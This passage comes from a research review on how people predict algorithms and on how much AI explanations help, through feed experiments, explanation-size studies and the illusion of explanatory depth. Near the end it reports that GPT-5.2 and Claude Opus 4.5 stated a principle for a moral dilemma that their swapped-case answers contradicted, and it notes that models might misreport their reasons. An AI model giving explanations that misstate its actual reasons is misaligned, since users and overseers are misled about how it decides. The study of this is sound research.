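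The researchers judged that 17 of the 28 participants would change their theories in response to new information. Eight held theirs rigidly, and these people tended to rely on their own observations of the platform and had less input from others. Participants in the experiment similarly lacked input from others, since they had to work alone. Other people can suggest a factor that someone would never have thought of.

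### Does "if and only if" hold?

Popowski and colleagues decided for themselves whether each algorithm met each criterion, and allowed only yes or no as an answer. They accept that the criteria are matters of degree and that there is no obvious point at which a combination of factors stops being compact. Some of their decisions are debatable. For example, they classed writing quality as available partly because long descriptions are a sign of good writing, but they instructed GPT-4o to treat wordiness as a sign of bad writing. This mismatch may be one reason unusually few people fully identified the writing-quality algorithm.

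If researchers could choose these labels after seeing the results, no result could count against the theory. Whenever people predicted a complicated algorithm, the theory's defenders could say that it must have been compact after all. Pascual-Leone made a similar complaint about chunking in Halford's theory. Popowski and colleagues guarded against this problem by publicly registering their study before running it. But an earlier version of the study, with twelve algorithms, had produced a result that didn't fit the theory.

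One of those twelve algorithms ranked posts by likes divided by views. The researchers had labelled it available and aligned but not compact, so people should have failed to predict it, yet they did significantly better than chance. Many used wrong theories about how it ranked posts, and a simulation showed that those theories could account for their success. In a further study, the researchers lowered people's accuracy by choosing posts on which the wrong theories failed. They left this algorithm out of the final experiment because it overlapped too much with familiar factors and because combining only two factors made it a borderline case for compactness.

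These are reasonable grounds, and Popowski and colleagues report the whole episode. But they kept the ranking by likes, for which wrong theories worked even better. Keeping it does not affect their main result, because the other four passing algorithms also reached at least 79.6 per cent. Losing the borderline case is more serious, because many useful algorithms combine two or three familiar factors in a simple way, and the final experiment provides little evidence about them. The closest replacement ranks posts by likes minus twenty times retweets, divided by views, which hardly anyone would guess.

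The earlier study had also included all five algorithms that met the three criteria, so the final experiment did not test the "if" half of the claim on any new algorithm. It was a harder test of the "only if" half, because sixteen of the twenty algorithms that failed the criteria were new. People did poorly on all of them.

Some of the failing algorithms were very strange, however. One ranked posts by the proportion of odd digits in their engagement numbers, and another by how closely they related to winter, which these posts rarely mentioned. Popowski and colleagues admit that some of the algorithms are contrived, and explain that designers have little reason to build something both complicated and inaccurate. People unsurprisingly could not predict these algorithms, and we can learn little from that about algorithms that only just miss one of the criteria.

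Random swaps also limit how accurately anyone can predict a feed. If a noisy feed follows its concept for only 70 per cent of pairs, someone who knows the concept and applies it perfectly will be right 70 per cent of the time. Even without deliberate noise, accuracy is limited in the same way when a person and an algorithm disagree about which posts are toxic. So it is almost true by definition that people need concept agreement to predict an algorithm accurately from its concept. More informatively, the experiment found that people often failed to settle on the right concept when the algorithm applied it badly. They also tolerated a fair amount of error, regularly keeping wrong theories that worked about 70 per cent of the time. Popowski and colleagues conclude that concept agreement is the most lenient of the three criteria.

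The test pairs were also unusually easy. Each pair had one post from the top eighth of the ranking and one from the bottom eighth, which is true of only about one in 32 of all possible pairs (2 × 1/8 × 1/8). People who disagree about whether a sarcastic post is toxic will still agree that a violent threat is more toxic than a notice about a town meeting. With posts from the middle of the ranking, accuracy would probably fall for toxicity and writing quality, but hardly at all for likes, which people can read off the post. The wide gaps also make it more striking that people could not predict the other algorithms.

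The theory also has no threshold for how accurate people's predictions must be to count as accurate. The gap between 61.6 and 79.6 per cent made this easy to ignore in the experiment, but an algorithm that people predict correctly 70 per cent of the time could count for or against the theory. Popowski and colleagues suggest replacing their yes-or-no labels with measurements. To measure availability, researchers could show people a feed, ask them to list what might be ordering it, and count how often they name the right factor. For compactness, they could use the length of the shortest description of the algorithm's behaviour. Like the length of Feldman's formulas, this would depend on which terms are allowed. For concept agreement, they could measure how often the algorithm's judgements match each user's own, which would show whether the people who predict an algorithm best are the ones who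 agree with it most.

### More time, other systems and the cases that matter

Participants had about 20 minutes with an algorithm that never changed, while people use real feeds for years and the platforms keep changing them. More time could make some unavailable concepts available. A few participants worked out unavailable algorithms in a single session, including the one that ranked posts by commas. Users can also work together, like the fans in *Let's Influence Algorithms Together* (2024), who build a shared understanding of a platform's algorithm and organise to influence it. The paper suggests that users can gradually make their folk theories more reliable by testing and refining them, although the theories often remain partly wrong.

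Popowski and colleagues agree that availability can grow over time, but think designers should not rely on users to discover a confusing algorithm slowly. A designer could make the concept visible from the start. In *First I "like" it, then I hide it*, Facebook users quickly formed theories when an interface gave them hints about what the algorithm was doing. People already think of engagement, but the problem is that each platform combines likes, replies and other signals in its own way. Popowski and colleagues suggest showing users a single engagement score or explaining the weights more precisely, but note that platforms may refuse because this would help people game the system.

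The experiment also covered only political posts and one kind of task. Popowski and colleagues expect the same gap between passing and failing algorithms in a more varied feed, but with more noise, because people would also consider differences in topic. They think personalised feeds may do well on availability and concept agreement, since "it picks what I like" is an obvious idea, but they did not test any. They recommend further experiments on hiring, search and insurance. No such test of the theory seems to have appeared by late 2026. A related questionnaire, *Perceived System Predictability* (2026), measures how well users feel they can predict a system, but they may be wrong.

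The experiment also did not test whether people can foresee an algorithm's errors. Popowski and colleagues say that foreseeing errors often requires knowing how an algorithm works inside, and that they would have to extend their theory to cover this. They give the example of a feed that ranks posts by engagement and moves inappropriate content down. This description is enough for someone browsing for entertainment, but a person who writes about past self-harm to find others in recovery needs to know exactly which posts the algorithm treats as inappropriate.

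## How large can an explanation be before it stops helping?

Someone who can't tell how a spam filter works by watching it might ask its makers for an explanation. The makers could say that it blocks messages from unknown senders that contain many links, or they could provide a table with forty rows. The first explanation leaves a lot out, and the second may be too long for anyone to use.

### What to count

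People usually keep an explanation small by limiting the number of rules or input features in it. But Doshi-Velez and Kim pointed out that nobody knows how to compare a model that uses few features with one that uses few examples. They proposed thinking in terms of cognitive chunks, which they define as the basic units of an explanation.

The units of an explanation can take different forms. A spam decision could be explained with raw features ("seven links"), concepts built from features ("looks like bulk mail") or whole messages that the filter treated the same way. How many units people can handle may depend on their form, since an example message contains far more information than a single feature. An explanation can also combine simpler units into a new one and then use that as a building block, which might limit how much the reader has to process at once.

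Doshi-Velez and Kim offered these as hypotheses and wanted researchers to test them in cheap experiments with simplified tasks. They also expected the answers to vary with the reader. An expert might prefer a somewhat larger model that confirms what they already know, and someone making a decision at a bedside has less time to read than a scientist.

### Rules for feeding aliens

Doshi-Velez and Kim then helped run two sets of these experiments. For the first, described in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) recruited 600 people online and told them that a machine learning system had learned what various aliens like to eat. Each question gave some facts about one alien, the system's rules for that alien and a suggested meal, and participants had to say whether the meal fitted the rules. Half of them instead answered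 equivalent questions about medicines for sick aliens. Because the questions were about aliens, participants could not rely on what they already knew about food or medicine.

The researchers wrote these rules by hand, rather than taking them from a machine that had learned them, so that they could vary one thing at a time, including the number of lines, the number of terms in each conclusion, how often the same condition appeared, and the number of newly defined concepts. For example, they might use one line to define an alien who is coughing or checking the news as "windy", and another to state that a windy alien wants fruit and grains at the weekend. They could also leave out the new word and state in a single longer line that an alien who is coughing or checking the news wants fruit and grains at the weekend.

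Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, recruited another 900 people and added two tasks. In one, participants chose a suitable meal themselves. In the other, they said whether changing one fact about the alien would change whether a meal was suitable. The table shows how many more seconds people took to answer correctly with each change to the rules, first for recipes and then for medicines.

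| Change to the rules | Narayanan and colleagues | Lage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.8 / 3.3 | 1.0 / 1.2 |
| One more term in each conclusion | 1.3 / 1.7 | 1.6 / 2.4 |
| One more appearance of a condition | 2.4 / 2.1 | 0.9 / 1.9 |
| One more new concept | 8.4 / 4.6 | 5.9 / 6.0 |
| Spelling concepts out instead of naming them | −15.3 / −11.8 | −7.9 / −13.0 |

New concepts slowed people down the most. In the second study, going from one new concept to five added about 24 seconds, while going from two lines to ten added eight or nine. The effect of repeating a condition was too small in that study to distinguish from chance.

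The result in the last row surprised the researchers, who had expected names to save time. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that a named concept makes people look in more than one place, first for the definition and then for the rule that uses it. A deeper reason may be that the names didn't work as chunks, because nobody had already learned that coughing aliens are windy. Each question also involved a different alien, so participants had little chance to learn. A nurse reading "sepsis", by contrast, already knows the concept. Lage and colleagues mention earlier work in which concepts that people recognised sometimes helped them predict a program's output faster.

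The size of the rules had little effect on accuracy. In the first study, people made slightly more mistakes as the rules got longer. With medicines, they made slightly fewer as the number of new concepts grew, possibly because the harder rules made them think more carefully. In the second study, no change to the rules reliably affected accuracy. But the researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so harder rules would mostly have slowed them down. The researchers also excluded nearly everyone who failed the practice questions, and analysed only 452 of the first 600 people and 367 of the next 900. Many of those left out were rushing to get paid, but some may have found even the practice rules too hard.

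So people who can follow such rules at all can follow ten lines of them, given enough time. This fits Halford and colleagues' account of segmentation, because a reader can scan for the line that applies and ignore the others.

### One price, two factors or eight

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) used a more realistic model, which estimated the prices of flats in New York. The model was a linear regression, which multiplies each fact about a flat by a fixed weight and adds up the results. One version used two facts and another used eight.

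In both versions, each bathroom added $350,000. The other weights in the following example are invented. Suppose a one-bedroom flat has one bathroom and 770 square feet, each square foot adds $1,000, and the model starts from −$200,000. The two-factor explanation of the price is:

−$200,000 + (1 × $350,000) + (770 × $1,000) = $920,000

The eight-factor explanation contains the same three amounts and six more:

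| Fact about the flat | Value | Weight | Effect on price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrooms | 1 | $60,000 | +$60,000 |
| Total rooms | 3 | $10,000 | +$30,000 |
| Days on the market | 50 | −$200 | −$10,000 |
| Monthly maintenance fee | $1,000 | −$60 per dollar | −$60,000 |
| Miles from the subway | 0.2 | −$100,000 | −$20,000 |
| Miles from a school | 0.5 | $50,000 | +$25,000 |

Together these six add $25,000, for a price of $945,000. The researchers rounded every prediction to the nearest $100,000, so both versions would give this flat a price of $900,000. The factors don't interact, so a reader can deal with them one at a time. But the longer explanation requires eight multiplications instead of two, and it doesn't show that six of them leave the rounded price unchanged.

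The first experiment had 1,250 participants. About a fifth had no model, and the rest saw one of four versions of the model, with two factors or eight and with the weights visible or hidden. Everyone saw all eight facts about each flat, and everyone with a model saw the same predictions on the ordinary flats. After practising on ten flats, they guessed what the model would predict for each of twelve new ones, saw its prediction, and then estimated the real price.

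People who saw the weights of the two-factor model were the best at predicting it, as the researchers had expected. People who saw the weights of the eight-factor model were the worst. They did worse than people who saw no weights, even though they had a complete and correct account of how the model worked. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but they found the same result in a second experiment with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high.

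Being able to predict the two-factor model did not help people use it. On ordinary flats, they followed its price estimates no more closely than other people followed those of the eight-factor model with hidden weights. Most would have done better to copy the model's estimate, because their adjustments usually made it less accurate.

The last flat in the test had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it much too high. Both versions would price the flat in the example above at $1.6 million if it had two extra bathrooms, because the model adds $350,000 for each bathroom even if buyers wouldn't want it. People who could see the model's weights corrected its price less than people who couldn't, even though the weights make this mistake easy to foresee.

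Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights were distracting people from the flat. In a third experiment, participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and those shown the weights then corrected its mistakes better than those shown the weights in the earlier experiments. In a fourth, some participants saw a note pointing out that the flat was unusual, and the harm from showing the weights almost disappeared. Similarly, the mechanics who looked at an incomplete fault tree knew that ignitions fail, but the list didn't remind them of it.

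The evidence about mistakes comes mainly from that single made-up flat with three bathrooms. For a real flat with one bedroom and two bathrooms, showing the weights did not reliably change how far people departed from the model's price. Still, the result is a serious problem for anyone who publishes a model's workings hoping that users will catch its errors.

### A limit of 32 concepts

Explanations of image-recognition systems often use concepts in place of numbers. For example, the explanation for labelling a photo "bedroom" might be that it contains a bed and a lamp. According to *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022), earlier methods used between 112 and 1,197 concepts, and nobody had checked whether people could reason with so many. The experiments varied the number of concepts and measured how quickly and accurately people recognised them in images. They also tested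 how well people could predict the system's output from an explanation, and how much correctness people would give up for simplicity. The paper puts the upper limit at 32 concepts.

That is about eight times what people can hold in working memory, but the two figures don't conflict, because someone with a list of concepts beside a photo can check them one at a time. The limit probably depends as much on how much checking people are willing to do as on how much they can do.

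The paper also found that some concepts were harder for a computer to learn to recognise than the scenes they were supposed to explain. This was true of at least one of the five concepts that counted most towards each of the ten kinds of scene it examined. Cutting the list to 32 concepts would not solve this.

### Measuring the load of a graph

Designers who want to limit the size of an explanation need a way to measure it before anyone reads it. Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues tried to provide one for graphs in *COGAM* (2020). They started with two common kinds of explanation. A sparse linear model gives each of a few features a single weight, which can be shown as a bar. A generalised additive model gives each feature its own curve, which might show, for example, that the price of a house rises with its age up to a point and then falls. Curves fit the data better, but twelve of them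 are a lot to take in.

Their method, also called COGAM, mixes the two. It drops the features that matter least, straightens the curves that are nearly straight and smooths the rest. This produces many possible explanations, and the designer can choose among them by accuracy and by mental load. Research on graph reading suggests that people break a curve into sections wherever it changes direction, so a curve that rises, falls and rises again has three. To set the relative weights of sections, straight lines and bars, the researchers timed 305 people as they studied and memorised different explanations. The resulting formula is:

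load = sections of curves + 1.83 × straight-line graphs + 0.69 × bars

Four bars and two curves with three sections each would have a load of 4 × 0.69 + 6, or about 8.8. Twelve bars would have a load of about 8.3, and twelve curves with three sections each would have a load of 36.

The evidence for the formula is limited. Under the formula, each extra bend in a curve adds reading time, but the timing study could hardly test this because nearly all its curves had a similar number of bends. When the researchers counted bends and curves separately, extra bends went with slightly shorter reading times. Their full statistical model also explained only about a third of the variation in reading time.

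The comparison that followed does not depend on the formula being exact. The researchers gave each of 398 people one of three explanations of a model that predicts house prices from up to twelve features. One explanation used only bars, one used only curves, and one was a COGAM mixture about as accurate as the curves. People studied their explanation, drew what they remembered of it, and then saw it again while answering questions about how the price would change if one feature changed.

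| Measure | Bars | Mixture | Curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading time | Shorter | Shorter | Longest |
| Memory for the explanation | Better | Better | Worst |
| Answers to "what if" questions | Worst | Middle | Best |

How large an explanation should be depends partly on whether people can look at it when they need it. The explanation that people found hardest to remember was the most useful when they had it in front of them. Some participants said they had to do the arithmetic themselves with bars but could read the answer off a curve.

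Participants had to score at least 80 per cent on a graph-reading test, and only 398 of the 1,858 people who started the study passed. Abdul and colleagues conclude that most of the public could not use explanations like these effectively. Difficulty reading graphs is a more basic obstacle than the number of bends in them.

### The cognitive window

In all the experiments described so far, the explanation was meant to help people predict, check or use a model. In the 1980s Donald Michie, a pioneer of machine learning, set a harder test, in which a machine had to teach people what it had learned so that they became better at the task themselves.

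Experts had trouble understanding the decision trees that early programs learned for chess endgames, because the trees were too complex (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020, *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*). A later program's designers limited each of its definitions to about seven rules, a number they took from Miller's paper on memory. Ai and colleagues wanted a better-founded limit. They measure the effect of an explanation as the average score of people who studied examples with the explanation, minus the average score of people who studied the examples alone. If the result is negative, the explanation did harm.

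They proposed that a machine's rules help people only if they fall inside a "cognitive window" with two bounds. The first concerns learning the rules. Ai and colleagues assume that people learn by searching among possible rules, and that an explanation does harm when there are too many possibilities to search. They count these as

*m*ⁿ × *p*^((1 + *j*)*n*)

where *n* is the number of rules, *p* the number of basic concepts, *m* the number of templates a rule can follow and *j* the most conditions a rule can have. Their own experiment had four templates, two concepts and at most two conditions, so each extra rule multiplies the possibilities by 4 × 2³, or 32. Two rules give 1,024 possibilities, four give about a million, and seven give about 34 billion.

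The second bound concerns applying the rules. An explanation has no benefit if following it takes at least as much mental work as finding the answer without it. Ai and colleagues estimate this work by adding up the symbols a person would have to keep track of at each step. Just representing a position in noughts and crosses takes ten symbols, one for each square and one for the board.

An experiment tested the theory with a disguised version of noughts and crosses called the Island Game. The nine squares became nine territories on three islands, and a player won by taking a whole island or three territories with the same resource. A program learned to win from positions one, two or three moves from victory. Participants tried some positions, studied nine examples with or without explanations based on the program's rules, and then tried again.

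The main comparison used 58 people recruited online, 29 in each group. Ai and colleagues chose them because their scores before the training were close to average.

- With one move to go, the explanations made no difference. The rule was to find a move that wins, which is what anyone would do anyway.
- With two moves to go, people who saw explanations did better. In terms of noughts and crosses, the rule was to make a move that leaves you with two lines you could complete next turn and your opponent with none. Your opponent can block only one of them. Checking for this is much less work than imagining every reply.
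- With three moves to go, people did worse after seeing the explanations. The program's strategy took seven rules, and they apparently learned only part of it.

The theory predicts this pattern, but the evidence is only three results from one game. The theory also did not specify in advance how many rules would be too many. Ai and colleagues worked that out from participants' written descriptions of their strategies, which rarely covered more than two rules in the online group or four in a small group of students. These descriptions came from the same experiment, so they aren't independent support for the limit. The comparison of scores included only nine of the students, and the explanations had no clear effect on them. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses also found no consistent effect, perhaps because the adults already knew the game and the schoolchildren had too much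 to take in.

With two moves to go, the explanations helped, but only two of the 37 written descriptions from online participants who had seen them were of good quality. People apparently learned to choose better moves without being able to say why the moves were good.

### Teaching the parts first

If seven rules are too many to learn at once, a teacher might introduce them in stages. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* with merge sort, which sorts items by repeatedly combining short sorted lists into longer ones. Their program needed five rules to describe merge sort from scratch, but only three if it already had the concept of merging two sorted lists. Someone who learns to merge first should therefore have fewer possibilities to search when they learn to sort.

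Participants sorted pictures of fruit by weight, using an on-screen balance that compared two at a time. Some learned merging before sorting, and others the reverse. Half of each group saw explanations of merging. Of the 124 people recruited, the researchers analysed the 79 whose scores on a reasoning test were close to average.

People who learned merging first were better at sorting in the final test. The explanations had no significant effect on scores in merging or sorting. Among people who learned merging first without explanations, the share of attempts that resembled merge sort rose from 2.5 per cent in training to 10 per cent in the test, which suggests that a few of them worked out the method themselves.

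The timing of the sorting test may explain part of this. Everyone took it last, so those who learned merging first took it right after their sorting practice. The others learned merging in between and had more time to forget. A fairer comparison would have given both groups the same gap between sorting practice and the test.

Even so, the result is consistent with the experiments with aliens. "Windy" slowed people down when they first met it in the middle of a question. Merging was also a new concept, but participants practised it on its own before they needed it. A new concept may be worth introducing if people have time to learn it first.

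### Small models and short acquaintance

Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, argue that even a very large model can stay understandable if people can read it in parts. A decision tree with ten yes-or-no questions in a row can have 1,024 endings, too many to study. But a person who wants to know why their loan was refused only has to follow one path of ten answers. They learn little from that path about the tree's decisions for other people. They may also misread the tree. Sokol and Vogt cite a study in which users tended to assume that the first question was the most important, which isn't necessarily true.

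This works because a tree deals with one question at a time. A neural network processes its inputs all together, so there may be no short path to follow. That difference limits how far the results in this section apply to current AI systems. The rules for aliens had at most ten lines besides their definitions, the price models used at most twelve features, and the Island Game has nine territories. None of these experiments used a large language model. In most of them the explanation was the model itself or a direct translation of it, so a short explanation could still be complete. A short explanation of a large network has to leave things out, so it may mislead people even if they find it easy to read.

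Shortening an explanation can do harm in simpler systems too. Lage and colleagues describe a study by Kulesza and others in which people needed fairly complete explanations to form accurate mental models of a recommendation system. The two-factor model of flat prices avoided this problem only because the other six factors hardly mattered.

Participants in these experiments also spent at most an hour or so with a model they would never see again, while a doctor or a bank clerk may use the same system for years. Like the student who learned to remember 79 digits, a clerk who sees the same eight factors every day might learn to recognise common combinations at a glance. But practice might not help her notice the flat with three bathrooms, and she may even look less carefully at each case once the explanation is familiar.

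The size of an explanation is harder to measure when it comes from a language model, because it is usually written in ordinary sentences. "This looks like a scam" is one chunk to most readers, while a sentence of the same length about an unfamiliar tax rule may be five chunks. Researchers could test how much of such an explanation people can use by copying the design of the experiment with flats. They would keep the model's answers the same, vary only the explanation, and include some wrong answers.

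## Do explanations give people understanding, or only the feeling of it?

A user who is told that their spam filter blocked a message "because it looks like a scam" probably feels that they understand the filter a little better. They may be right, but people are poor judges of their own understanding, and an explanation can strengthen the feeling without helping them predict what the filter will do.

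### How well do people understand a zip?

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to think they understand how things work in more detail than they do. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and then rated how well they understood 48 things, such as a zip or a can opener. They wrote step-by-step accounts of how four of these things work, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Participants rated their understanding lower after trying to explain than they had before.

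General overconfidence does not fully explain this illusion. *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing* (Silk-Eglit and Kurtz, 2011) reports that it was much smaller for facts, such as capital cities, and stories, such as film plots, and absent for procedures such as cooking pasta. One likely reason is that people can easily test themselves on these. They can try to recall the capital of Peru, for example, but they rarely try to explain how a zip works. Rozenblit and Keil also found the illusion strongest for devices whose workings are visible. A person looking at a zip can work out a good deal on the spot, and may think they already knew it. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may similarly mistake information they could easily get from a search engine or an AI for their own knowledge.

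People may also be answering an easier question than the one the psychologist meant. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone trying to connect a phone to a wireless speaker who asks "How does this work?" and wants instructions, not an account of radio waves. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz tested this on 83 students, who explained a zip and a hand-operated air pump. Some first rated their general understanding, as in the original study, and others first rated their knowledge of the mechanical workings. The more specific instruction made the illusion much smaller for the zip and eliminated it for the pump.

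A person who rates their understanding of a zip at six out of seven may only mean that they know what it is for and how to use it. They can also predict that pulling the slider up will close it, even if they explain badly why it does. The illusion of explanatory depth is that people overrate their understanding of mechanisms. To find out whether they also overrate how well they can predict what a thing will do, researchers have to ask them for predictions.

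Chromik and colleagues (2021) tested for the illusion in people without technical training, using AI explanations that showed how much each input feature had raised or lowered the result of a single decision. People rated their understanding of the model lower after the researchers had examined that understanding. According to a brief summary in *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), they also did poorly at predicting the model's decisions in new cases. This was partly because they assumed that what was true of one case was true of the whole model. For instance, if a short credit history had lowered one applicant's score, they might expect it to lower everyone's by the same amount.

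### Ratings and results

In 2020, Hase and Bansal compared people's ratings of explanations with how well the explanations helped them predict a model's output. They tested five kinds of explanation, including weights for each feature, short rules and similar examples, on models that classified text or tables of data. They found clear evidence of better predictions in only two cases. Feature weights helped people predict the model's output on tables of data, and similar examples helped in counterfactual tests, where people predicted the output for an altered input. People's ratings did not show which explanations had helped.

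Researchers still often measure understanding by asking people to rate their own. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) found that when a language model described technical charts about an AI system, people rated their understanding 0.35 points higher on a five-point scale, and their trust 0.26 points higher. The extra trust came largely from the feeling of understanding. These ratings are good evidence that people liked the descriptions, but they can't show whether people learned anything about the system.

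In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants judged whether a language model's answers were correct and said whether each explanation helped them understand how the model had reached its answer. They rated the model's own reasoning lowest, finding it helpful 56.5 per cent of the time, and rated justifications generated afterwards, independently of that reasoning, highest. Ranking the explanations by how accurately participants judged the answers gave a different order. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, meaning how understandable it seems to people, from its usefulness and its faithfulness. Participants who thought they were rating usefulness or faithfulness were apparently rating plausibility.

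Plausible explanations can also change what people do. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations made people follow an AI's predictions more often, without making their decisions meaningfully more accurate. Persuasive explanations also made people slower, and fewer people were more accurate than the AI.

### Predicting a model from its own explanation

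Anyone can get a language model to explain its own answers in ordinary sentences. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether these self-explanations help someone predict how the model will answer similar questions. Suppose a model says that a patient does not have heart disease because his cholesterol is normal. A reader then has reason to expect a different answer for a similar patient with high cholesterol.

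The researchers collected 7,000 pairs of questions on health, business and moral dilemmas. Most came from real records, and the two questions in a pair differed in at most two features. Eighteen models answered and explained the first question, and other language models, standing in for people, predicted the answer to the second. These predictors always saw the first answer, but saw the explanation only half the time. If their accuracy is *a* without the explanation and *b* with it, the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers is

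(*b* − *a*) / (1 − *a*)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 75 to 84 per cent, for example, the improvement is 9 points out of a possible 25, or 36 per cent.

Explanations from each of the eighteen models raised accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 points, or 11 to 36.5 per cent of the possible improvement. But any sensible justification of the first answer might have helped as much, even if it revealed nothing about the particular model. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one from another family's model that had given the same answer. The table shows the share of the possible improvement that the original and replacement explanations each produced.

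| Model family | Its own explanation | Another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outside observer lacks. A model's own explanations had a small but consistent advantage across model families. Explanations from another model, which had no access to how the first one had decided, gave about nine tenths of the benefit. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from reading a reasonable argument for the answer, perhaps because models trained on similar material often decide for similar reasons.

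Depending on the model, between about 6 and 15 per cent of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same. Anyone who believed the stated principle would have wrongly predicted both models' second answers, and would have had no reason to doubt the principle from the first answer alone.

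Explanations were least useful for moral dilemmas, where they achieved 6 per cent of the possible improvement, and most useful for diagnosing diabetes, at 42.8 per cent. Mayne and colleagues think the models mainly had trouble putting complicated reasons into words. Most of the other results do not suggest that models hide their reasons on sensitive subjects, although the moral dilemmas result might. When models predicted people's incomes, changes to education or occupation made misleading explanations more likely, while changes to race, sex or age made no difference. However, these were ordinary questions, and models might behave differently if they had an incentive to misreport their reasons.

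Some of the failures had nothing to do with explanations, because no one can perfectly predict a model that gives different answers to the same question. For one Qwen model, a predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer would have achieved 77.8 per cent of the possible improvement. A predictor given the model's explanations achieved 35.6 per cent, so inconsistency accounts for only part of the shortfall.

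### Fluent explanations and informative ones

The form of an explanation also affects how much it helps in predicting a model's answers. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, three small models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and GPT-5-mini predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage. The table shows how many percentage points each type of explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions.

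| Explanation of the first answer | Gain across the three models |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| The sentence that most influenced the answer | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| A justification written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Influential text rewritten as a fluent sentence | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| The words that most influenced the answer | −1.1 to 0.6 |

Quoting the influential sentence in a rigid template worked far better than having a language model turn the evidence into smooth prose. Quoting single words did not help, presumably because "1263" means little without its sentence.

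The step-by-step reasoning did best, but much of what it conveyed was about the passage. One question asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, but the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine. The reasoning included this fact, so GPT-5-mini correctly predicted that the model would decline to answer. The same fact would help predict any competent reader's response. The Llama model's reasoning added 24 points when GPT-5-mini was predicting Llama, and still added an average of 18.2 when it was predicting the other two models.

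### More confidence, little more accuracy

The predictors in both of these studies were language models, but *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* also tested 28 people. They saw a yes-or-no question and the answer given by a "robot", which was GPT-4, and then predicted the robot's answer to a changed question. The original question might be whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and the changed one whether it could outrun a sports car. People predicted first without GPT-4's explanation of its original answer and then with it.

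With the explanation, participants' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent (guessing would give about 50). The paper calls this gain in accuracy a modest benefit, but it is about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. Confidence rose much more than accuracy, as the illusion of explanatory depth would lead one to expect. The study is small and GPT-4 is an old model, so it can't settle how much people gain from current models' explanations.

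The result also varied with the type of change. When the new question added background facts, accuracy rose from 76 to 82 per cent. When it reversed an assumption in the original, accuracy rose only from 36 to 40 per cent, so people did worse than a coin toss with or without help.

Participants' written reasons show when an explanation is useful. Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that applied directly to the new question. For example, one mentioned a programme that gives free or cheaper lunches to eligible pupils, and a participant used this to work out what GPT-4 would say about how many pupils are guaranteed lunch. Explanations didn't help when the new question changed something they had not covered. GPT-4 had said that a dealer could buy a Boeing 737 "if all conditions align", and when the conditions changed, a participant couldn't tell what it would say. Explanations sometimes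 misled participants. One compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant relied on this comparison to predict what GPT-4 would say about police officers. The paper describes such details as persuasive but not diagnostic, since they sound relevant without determining the model's next answer.

The language models that made the same kind of prediction gained far more from explanations than people did. Accuracy rose by about 30 points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one, which had less room to improve. The figures aren't strictly comparable with the human results, because they average over more questions and explanations from more models. The predicting models could also decline to guess, and part of their gain may come from doing so less often once they had an explanation. Even so, the gap is wide enough to cast doubt on using language models to find out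 what helps people.

### Reading more into an explanation than it contains

People often draw conclusions that an explanation can't support, even when they have read it correctly. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people about a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. Each saw three explanations of one applicant's score:

- a list of how much each of six facts had raised or lowered it
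- the smallest changes that would have raised it to 50
- curves showing how it would change if one fact changed and the rest stayed the same

The interviewees answered the same four questions with each explanation, although no single explanation contained all four answers. They were usually right about what an explanation showed. When it didn't contain the answer, they seldom noticed, and inferred one from their own assumptions about how the explanation worked. Four interviewees assumed that if a fact had lowered the score, the sign and size of its effect showed which way to change it. But if having two credit cards lowers an applicant's score, the model wouldn't necessarily give a higher score for one card than for three. All nine interviewees used the shape of the curves to judge which facts had mattered most. A steep curve shows that changing a fact would change the score a lot, but not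 how much that fact contributed to the current score.

Xuan and colleagues call such explanations leaky because they hide how they were made, which readers need to know to understand the explanations' limits. More information did not reliably solve the problem. When the interviewees saw all three explanations together, they tended to pick a favourite and treat the others as confirmation. A chatbot that supplied the right explanation for each question also left many mistakes in place, because it never explained what was wrong with the original inference. The interviewees' interpretations could be made to fit almost any new evidence, like the vague theories people form about social media feeds.

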